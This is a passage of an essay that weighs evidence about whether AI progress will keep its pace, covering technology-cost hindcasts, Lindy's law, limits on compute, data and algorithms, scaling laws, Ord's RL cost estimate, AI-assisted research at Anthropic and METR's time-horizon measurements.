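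Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts, each of which used only five past yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. Farmer and Lafond could match these larger errors by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the next year's change, so that good years tend to follow good years.

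Their fuller formula also gives the chance that a technology will be no cheaper after a given time even though its trend is intact. The table shows the results for three technologies, based on their estimates.

| | Average yearly fall in cost | Chance of no fall over 2 years | Chance of no fall over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| Solar modules | 10% | 22% | 8% |
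| Primary aluminium | 2% | 39% | 30% |

If improvement had ended, so that the drift was zero, costs would have a 50% chance of not falling over any given period. Two years without a fall in solar module costs are therefore only about 2.3 times as likely if improvement has ended as if it has continued, which is weak evidence that it has ended. For transistors the ratio is more than 50. AI has improved faster than either on METR's measure, so two years without any gain would be strong evidence that something had changed, though a single disappointing quarter would be much weaker evidence.

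The table cannot show that a trend will continue, because every figure in it assumes that the drift continues. The sample also favours trends that lasted, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full record. One of these was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Dropping them suited the study's purpose, but someone forecasting partway through those records could not have known which technologies to drop. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years.

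Later comparisons found errors in the other direction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The ranges from simple models contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because policies and markets had transformed the energy sector. One of the researchers, Laura Diaz Anadon, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered only one period and a group of technologies that tend to move together.

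Trends can also speed up. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) examined eight energy-related technologies, mainly kinds of lighting, and found that in five of them costs had begun to fall faster with experience than before. A forecaster who assumed that any change in these trends would be a slowdown would have been wrong about most of them.

All these studies concern cost, whereas the argument about AI is mostly about performance. The performance of technologies has improved less smoothly. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, followed 25 technologies in six markets, covering 804 technology-years. Even within a single market, Moore's law did not hold for all the technologies. A model in which performance jumps, stays flat and then jumps again predicted better than smooth curves, whether exponential or S-shaped.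 If AI improves this way, a sceptic who took the first plateau for the end of progress would often be wrong.

### Bends called too early, and bends that came

Solar power is the standard example of experts predicting too early that growth would level off. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, reproduces a chart of projections from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. Year after year, the agency projected that new installations would level off almost at once, but they kept growing. (The agency presents many of these projections as scenarios based on government policy, so they are not quite forecasts.) *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that energy models have systematically overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. There may be a social reason. The energy researcher Ajay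 Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% price drop in ten years, even though solar had already had one.

Official projections had solar growth slowing too early, but simple extrapolation overestimated it. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027 if the growth trend continued. In 2024 it still supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy consumption.

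Alexander's other example is birth rates. The United Nations has repeatedly projected that the decline would slow in countries where birth rates are falling, but the rates have kept falling at about the same pace. South Korea's may have levelled off last year, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

The airspeed record did level off. It had risen through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets, with each generation improving until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. The record for jet aircraft has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. The rocket-powered X-15 had flown at twice that speed in 1967, so faster flight was physically possible. But few customers would pay for more speed, and nobody developed the next generation.

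Chip clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, rose from under one megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and have not doubled since. For decades, smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so chips could run faster without overheating. When the voltage could fall no further, more speed meant more heat. Manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip, and total computing power kept growing.

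These four cases cannot supply a base rate, because people remember them for how they turned out, but they can show what a forecaster could have known beforehand. The causes would have helped a forecaster more than the shape of the curves, since all four curves had been fairly regular. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that, if trends continued, chips would soon give off as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. Gott's formula, applied in 2002 to a trend then 31 years old, gives only a 6% chance of an end within two years, but an engineer who had worked out the heat had good reason to set that figure aside.

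People who predicted an early end to solar growth could not point to a limit like that. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, more production lowered costs again, and costs were not close to any known floor. Aircraft speed had the opposite economics, because each gain cost more and appealed to fewer customers. An economist could have predicted that airspeeds would plateau, but would have had trouble saying when. Birth rates are a harder case because they cannot fall below zero, but nobody had a well-tested account of where above zero they would settle. A forecast that they were about to level off therefore had little support.

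AI resembles solar power in some ways, notably in the strong demand for each improvement. It also resembles clock speeds, because scaling consumes physical inputs that may run short. But a shortage could end one kind of scaling without stopping overall progress, just as chips kept improving after clock speeds stalled.

### Whether an unexplained trend is evidence at all

The physicist David Deutsch would object to much of this. In a 2009 talk he argued that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. He said that people who are told a trend will continue are "being told a wizard did it" unless they are also given such an explanation of its cause.

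Some sceptics apply this to AI, arguing that language models improved mainly because developers scaled up data and computing power. If those run short, anyone who still expects the trend to continue is assuming that someone will find a new source of progress in time. Such a discovery might take two years, 20 or 200, and nobody can predict the date from the amount of money or the number of researchers involved. It was also possible seven years ago, when few people would have called it imminent, and wanting the trend to continue is not a reason to call it imminent now.

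This is a good argument against extending a trend past the point where its known causes give out. It doesn't justify near certainty that progress will end, because if nobody can tell whether the next idea is two years away or 200, nobody can be 99% sure that it is more than two years away. The sceptic also needs to show that the known causes are giving out, which is itself a forecast and needs its own explanation.

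Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts are the best evidence against the objection in its general form. Their forecasts used no information about why any technology was improving, yet the errors stayed within predictable bounds. Defenders of extrapolation add that people usually list only the causes they can see. There may also be a broader cause, such as the profit to be made from a better product, which draws in new methods when old ones stop improving, as when jet engines replaced propellers. Deutsch could reply that the hindcasts worked because demand and production were growing for all the technologies, and that progress stopped where this cause was missing, as with airspeed after 1976.

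The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why data alone cannot settle such a dispute. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every green emerald anyone examines fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second statement implies that the emeralds still unexamined by then are blue. Likewise, "AI capability grows exponentially" and "AI capability grows exponentially until 2027 and then stops" both fit every measurement made so far. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people had used successfully in past predictions.

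The philosopher of science John Norton gave a more useful answer. His material theory of induction holds that no general rule makes inferences from past to future sound, and that each inference depends on some fact about its subject. Chemists can measure the melting point of a few samples of bismuth and conclude that all bismuth melts at 271°C, because samples of an element are alike in that respect. They cannot do the same with wax, since "wax" covers many different mixtures. On this view, the record of other technologies bears on AI if the conditions that kept those trends going also hold for AI, such as buyers who reward improvement and producers who can keep increasing their effort. A forecaster can check those conditions without a complete theory of intelligence. This is less than Deutsch asks for but more than Alexander's default requires, since that default is meant for people who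 know only the trend's age.

Alexander asks anyone who predicts a break for a model of the causes or a reason to reject Lindy's law, which puts the burden of proof on sceptics. A sceptic can answer that continuation is also a prediction and needs an argument too. Odds can show how much evidence each side needs. Starting from Gott's formula, someone needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 28 to be 99% sure that a seven-year trend will last two more years, and about 350 to be 99% sure that it will end within that time. The sceptic therefore needs a ratio about 12 times as large. This difference comes entirely from the prior, and someone who started at even odds would need the same ratio for either conclusion.

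### Combining a base rate with a causal estimate

Forecasters can use what they know about causes to choose a base rate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues (2024) did this for energy. Experts are poor at forecasting costs directly, but they can judge how complex a design is and how much customising each installation needs. Sievert and colleagues collected experts' ratings of these traits, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for past technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. Nobody has a comparable set of ratings and past rates for ways of improving AI, so forecasters there usually have to weigh a rough base rate against a causal model they only partly trust.

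A weighted average does this. Let c be the probability of an end to progress according to the causal model, b the base rate that applies if the model is wrong, and w the probability that the model is right. Then

P(end) = w × c + (1 − w) × b

Suppose a forecaster starts with a base rate of 20% for progress from scaling ending within two years. Her causal model, in which the inputs to scaling run out, puts the chance at 90%, and she is 60% sure that the model is right. Her estimate should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. A colleague has the same base rate, but his model has the inputs continuing to grow and puts the chance at only 2%. If he is also 60% sure of his model, his estimate is about 9%. The difference comes from their models, so they would do better to argue about the inputs than about Lindy's law.

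The weight given to a model matters most when the forecast is extreme. Suppose her model made an end completely certain. To reach 99% overall, she would still have to be 98.75% sure that the model was right, because if it is wrong, the chance of an end drops back to 20%. If her colleague's model ruled out an end, he would have to be 95% sure of the model to put the chance of an end at 1%. An engineer calculating the heat from a faster chip might deserve that much trust. But the experts whom Meng and colleagues checked also knew their technologies well, and the true costs fell outside their ranges more often than outside those of a simple extrapolation.

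## What drives AI progress and what could stop it

A causal forecast of AI progress has to cover at least five inputs: computing power, money, data, algorithms and, by 2026, the research that AI systems do themselves. The table's growth rates for computing power and money come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November. The rates for text and algorithms are rough calculations, and the last row is METR's estimate for a single company.

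| Input | Recent growth | Nearest known limit | When it might bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 5 times a year | Length of a run, then supply of chips and electricity | About 2027 for length, about 2029 or 2030 for supply |
| Money spent on training | 3.5 times a year | What investors and customers can pay | About 2029 |
| Human-written text | About 2.2 times a year | Stock of public text | 2026 to 2032 |
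| Algorithms | 2 to 3 times a year | None known | No date |
| AI's help with research | Anthropic's progress about 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI | None obvious for the next year | No date |

### Computing power and money

Spending on training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, which roughly matches the fivefold annual growth in computing power. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from bigger budgets and the rest from better chips, so the growth depends mainly on whether companies can keep spending more.

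Training runs will probably soon stop getting longer, which would remove one source of growth in computing power. Epoch AI found that runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, the leading runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. The computing power used for training would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips at once.

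The leading AI companies have been acquiring chips faster than the world has been adding them. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. OpenAI's grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Anthropic's probably grew faster. They could outpace the world's supply because together they used only 15% to 20% of its working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power can't grow much faster than the world's.

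Keeping up fourfold growth at that point would mean more than doubling investment in AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, expects AI investment to total more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. If investment doubled each year, it would total $15 trillion from 2027 to 2030 alone.

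Revenue growth has so far given investors some reason to keep investing. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Even if revenue kept growing at that pace for another year or two, the industry would still be far short of $8 trillion a year.

This is a good reason to expect computing power to grow more slowly around 2029, but growth would still be far from zero. Suppose the world's AI computing power has just tripled in a year, so that two-thirds of it comes from new chips. If companies then spend the same amount every year, chips keep getting 49% better per dollar, and the old chips stay in use, total computing power still doubles in the first year, grows by 74% in the second and by 63% in the third. Epoch AI makes the same point and sees no reason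 to expect a "wall" in 2029.

Electricity could become scarce at about the same time. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030. At the same rate they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, which is more electricity than all American homes and businesses now buy. The limit looks serious for the 2030s and less so before then. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* considered power, chips, data and the unavoidable delays within a training run, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 400 times the largest run Epoch AI knows of, which trained xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. By comparison, each GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as many operations to train as the one before.

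Construction would also give some warning before computing power stopped growing. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so most of the largest sites that will open by 2028 are already under way. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, according to Epoch AI, compared with 1.5 million for the largest data centre today. For computing power to stop growing before 2028, companies would have to abandon half-built sites.

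### Data and algorithms

Text is the input closest to running out. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often a model can usefully reread the same text. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. This could happen sooner if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes the models cheaper to run. Silicon Canals reports that with five times the usual amount, the date moves to 2027.

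Finding more text of the same kind would not help for long. The computing power that pretraining needs is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, and developers usually increase both in equal proportion. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the amount of text must therefore grow about 2.2 times a year (the square root of five). Doubling the supply of text would delay a shortage by less than a year.

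Developers need ways to improve models without new human text, and some exist. Villalobos and colleagues listed training on text that models write, transferring skills from fields with plentiful data, and using methods that help models learn more from each token. RL training also partly avoids the need for new human text, but it requires a supply of tasks that developers can grade reliably.

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from less computing power. Researchers measure effective computing power by multiplying the actual amount of computing power by the gain in efficiency. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, puts its growth at about tenfold a year. If computing power grows fivefold a year, algorithms contribute a factor of two. The essay also cites a historical estimate of three- to fourfold growth in computing power, in which case algorithms would contribute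 a factor of about three. Nobody has identified a limit to how much algorithms can improve, but this is weaker evidence than a measurement would be, because companies keep their best data on the subject secret.

At these rates, if training budgets stopped growing, computing power would rise only as fast as chips improve, by 49% a year. If better algorithms still multiplied that growth by two or three, effective computing power would grow roughly three- to 4.5-fold a year instead of tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is between a half and two-thirds of the recent pace. The true figure could be lower, because researchers also need those chips to test new algorithms and would then be short of them.

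### How a scaling law works

For computing power, a simple scaling law is

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

L is the model's average prediction error after training with computing power C. L∞ is the error that would remain no matter how large C became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The remainder, a × C^(−α), is the reducible error. Researchers find a and α by fitting the formula to models trained with different amounts of computing power.

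With an exponent α of 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase requires adding ten times as much computing power as the first did, and it cuts the remaining reducible error by another 11%. To halve the reducible error, a developer needs 2^20 times the computing power, or about a million times.

OpenAI increased pretraining by about that much between GPT-1 and GPT-4. With this exponent, the improvement from a model that struggled to keep a paragraph coherent to one that could pass law exams corresponds to halving the reducible error. Ability improved greatly even though returns were diminishing the whole time.

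One reason is that the error is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unimportant. The error on a single token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a math problem depends on one token, where the writer chooses the right method. If a better model raises p for that token from 1% to 90%, the error there falls by 4.5, but the average over the whole solution falls by only 0.0045. That change would be hard to see on a scaling curve, even though the model has gone from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

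Long tasks also magnify small improvements. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps will finish a 200-step task 13% of the time. If the rate of mistakes falls to 0.5%, it finishes 37% of the time, and at 0.25% it finishes 61% of the time. (The rate of mistakes per step is not the same as prediction error, and nobody has a general formula for converting one into the other.)

A model's prediction error can also fall without making the model more useful. For this reason, Ord moves from scaling laws to measured results in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* When discussing that work, he imagined a model trained on Wikipedia plus an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its predictions would keep improving, but more rhymes would add little to what it could do. He suspects something similar happened after GPT-4, which had already learned from much of the best writing available.

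The formula has no term for usefulness, so it cannot give the point at which lower error stops mattering. It also cannot show whether anyone will be able to afford the next increase in C. GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in pretraining over GPT-4 was half of a full GPT step on a logarithmic scale. An 11% cut in reducible error could produce a disappointing model, as GPT-4.5 was, even if the scaling law still held.

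### Ord's million-fold calculation

In October 2025 Ord estimated how much RL training it would take to produce another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He used charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models, which have learned through RL to work through a problem at length before answering.

1. On AIME, a mathematics competition, spending 100 times as much computing power on each answer raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from about 20% to 80%.
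2. Increasing RL training 100-fold raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The slope was half as steep, so RL training needed twice as many factors of ten for the same gain. A 10,000-fold increase in RL training therefore matched a 100-fold increase in inference. Data for the later model o3 fitted this, with a 10,000-fold increase taking the score from about 26% to 88%.
3. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times as much inference is worth about as much as 100 times as much pretraining, which is roughly one GPT step.
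4. A thousand is three factors of ten. RL training needs twice as many, and six factors of ten make 1,000,000.

Scaling up RL training was inexpensive at first because RL was a small part of the total cost. In Ord's illustration, RL adds 1% to the cost of training o1 and 10% to the cost of training o3, so a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, as seemed to be the case with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A million-fold increase multiplies it by about half a million, which Ord rounds to a million.

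xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. To multiply that by a million, it would have to replace every chip with five new data centres of the same size, and then run them on five years' worth of the world's electricity.

Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the cost is far out of reach for now. The calculation strongly supports the claim that developers cannot get another GPT-sized jump just by multiplying the RL training of 2025. At least one sceptic has used it to support much more extreme odds, but it does not show that progress will end. Ord thought that a further tenfold increase in RL might bring another jump in reasoning ability, and he expected inference scaling to keep producing gains, at a rising cost per answer.

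The figure of one million is also imprecise, because its exponent is the product of two uncertain estimates. If a GPT step is worth 2.5 factors of ten in inference instead of three, and RL training needs 1.5 times as many factors of ten instead of twice as many, the figure falls from 1,000,000 to about 5,600. Equal errors in the other direction would raise it to more than 500 million. Ord's data came mostly from one company's results on one kind of problem, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original o1 charts.

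Epoch AI agreed that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, paying for more thinking often seems more efficient than paying for more RL training. But RL training also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference, including many of the tasks METR uses. For those tasks, an exchange rate between RL training and inference is meaningless. The newly possible tasks still tend to need long outputs, which cost money, and chips for inference are already scarce. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

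Later models have not shown the slowdown that many people expected as RL training became more expensive. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably return to its slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a large share of spending. According to METR's estimate, Anthropic's models were improving faster than before by October 2026. The prediction also covers 2027 and the whole industry, but progress in its first year has not matched it.

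Developers also returned to larger pretraining runs. Outside observers estimate that the best models of late 2025 had perhaps 10 to 25 times as much pretraining as the original GPT-4, along with far more RL training than earlier models of that size. In 2026, leaked material described Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as part of a new tier larger than its Opus models. These models combined several changes, so their results don't show how much each kind of scaling contributed. But they do suggest that GPT-4.5 was a poor test of whether bigger pretrained models were still worth building, because it lacked the full benefit of RL.

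### When one method runs out

Progress sped up just as many people thought pretraining had stalled. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have improved by six points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures at about the time those models were released, though perhaps not on tasks whose results are hard to check.

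Some forecasters treat this as the normal pattern, in which each method follows its own sigmoid and the next takes over as the previous one flattens. Alexander argues for a version of this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He addresses people who think AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI. Even if they are right about language models, he says, the missing invention might come soon.

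Alexander estimates how soon the next major advance could come by applying Lindy's law to past inventions. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. If nine years have passed since the last advance of that size, Gott's formula gives a 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, chance of waiting at least three more years for another, and so a 25% chance that it comes sooner. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in about five years.

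He also expects the next method to spread quickly. Going from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres. Leading companies also have proposals for new methods, but little reason to risk money on them while language models keep improving. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies tried these methods, before progress resumed from where it had stopped.

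Heavy investment in AI doesn't guarantee a breakthrough by any particular date. Fusion research has had brilliant physicists, large budgets and the prospect of an obvious reward for decades, but it hasn't produced a commercial power station. Most AI investment pays for data centres and products, so the total is a poor measure of how much fundamental research is being done. More chips let researchers test more ideas, but they help much less if the field lacks good ideas. A company may also have left a proposal unused because the idea doesn't work.

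If existing methods stopped working today, and only an advance as large as the transformer could replace them, Alexander's 25% figure would imply a 75% chance of a lull lasting at least three years. That would support a sceptic who thinks a long lull is likely, but not one who is 99% sure of it. A long lull is less likely if a smaller advance would be enough. Reasoning models arrived about two years ago, and the same formula gives a 3/(2 + 3), or 60%, chance of another advance of that size within three years. Neither figure deserves much trust, since each rests on the time since a single event, but the difference between them shows how much the chance of a lull depends on the size of the advance needed.

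### AI's contribution to AI research

By 2026 AI systems were helping to find those methods. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 people and examining internal data, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

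METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra speed, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR thinks other factors mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Different analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. The scores cover well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum on more and more of the tests. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, every estimate is above the earlier rate, whereas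 METR should have found a rate near zero if progress at Anthropic had already stopped.

The amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce is an independent clue. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Research involves much more than coding, but even if research output rose with only the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double it. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

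In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, where Anthropic's researchers had seen only "signs of life". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July.

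Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. In a note METR published in July, its researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this feedback. As a simple illustration, suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the one before. If a doubling also makes research 50% faster, the next one takes a third longer, and progress slows despite AI's help. If it makes research three times as fast, the next doubling takes a third less time.

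AI can help improve algorithms sooner than it can help build power stations and chip factories. If training budgets levelled off around 2029 and computing power grew by only 49% a year, algorithms would have to improve 6.7-fold a year to keep effective computing power growing tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would have to progress at 1.7 to 2.7 times their earlier pace. The speed-up at Anthropic suggests this might be possible, but it happened while the company's supply of chips was still growing very fast.

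## What benchmarks and fitted curves can show

A forecaster can check a causal model only against measurements of what AI systems can do. The most cited measurement in this debate is METR's time horizon, and its latest figures show no stall. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

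A curve fitted to benchmark results is strong evidence about the recent past but much weaker evidence about the next few years, because a curve that will soon flatten looks almost the same early on as one that won't.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The test METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering. Each task had written instructions and a program that scored the result. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and then suggest changes to it.

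1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. For 29% of the tasks it could not get valid timings and used an expert's figure.
2. Each AI system attempts the tasks several times without help. METR records success or failure and ignores how long the system took.
3. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success p to the human time t: ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t). A more capable system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
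4. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side of the formula is then zero, so log₂(t) = α/β.
5. METR plots the horizons of the leading systems against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The procedure uses release dates only in its last step. Nothing in the earlier steps forces horizons to grow exponentially, or at all, so the straight line is a real finding, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute.

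METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points imply that the fitted curve has a β of about 0.56, which means that each doubling of a task's length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by 0.57. On a nine-hour task, four times its horizon, the odds are about 1 to 3, or a 24% chance. The same curve gives 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

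A system with a two-hour horizon, meaning a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks, can do some of those tasks reliably and others hardly ever, rather than succeeding at each about half the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a system either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt. If the attempts had been independent, METR's type of curve would have predicted about 60%. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the number of attempts suggests.

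### How reliable the figures are

METR revised its test in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. When METR (2026) combined the new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the doubling time was still 196 days, though the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. That figure is an average over several years in which growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year more recently, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

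METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, although it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual models' horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

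The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line without changing its slope. At the current pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reached a given level by only about four months. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to faster engineers, for instance, the human times for those tasks would be too short and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

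The newest models are the hardest to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few tasks that long, and that many of the figures for how long those tasks take people were guesses. The model was also close to the top of what the test could measure. METR's November update added much longer tasks to address this, so the rise from 12 hours to 27 is measured across partly different tests.

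### Whether progress has sped up

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated since 2023. It used four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a fixed date.

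A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged each curve on data not used to fit it. It fitted the curves to the earliest few models and scored their predictions for later ones. Then it added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning training gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a modest change.

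The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the result may not extend to other work. Several other accelerating curves also forecast well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The test also provides little evidence about whether progress is approaching a ceiling, because none of the eight curves levels off, although two could have bent downwards if that had fit the data better.

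### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

A sigmoid that rises towards a ceiling K has the formula

S = K/(1 + 2^(−n))

where n is the number of early doubling times since the curve's midpoint, and is negative before it. The midpoint is also the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up. Long before it, S is almost equal to K × 2^n, which is an ordinary exponential. Dividing one formula by the other shows that the sigmoid falls short of this exponential by a fraction 2^n/(1 + 2^n), and the same fraction is the share of the ceiling that it has reached.

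| Position on the sigmoid | Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall below the exponential | Growth over the next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings before the midpoint | 3% | 1.94 times |
| 3 doublings before | 11% | 1.80 times |
| 1 doubling before | 33% | 1.50 times |
| At the midpoint | 50% | 1.33 times |
| 2 doubling times after | 80% | 1.11 times |

Three doublings before the midpoint, the gap between the exponential and the sigmoid is only 11%. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 56% below the central estimate to five and a half times that estimate. That one measurement could not distinguish the two curves even at the midpoint, because if the exponential were at 12 hours and the sigmoid at six, both would lie inside the interval.

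Pooling data from many models narrows the uncertainty, but forecasters have to estimate the exponential's growth rate from the same data they use to look for a slowdown. A slightly slower exponential can account for most of an early shortfall, so the bend in the curve becomes clear only after growth has slowed substantially.

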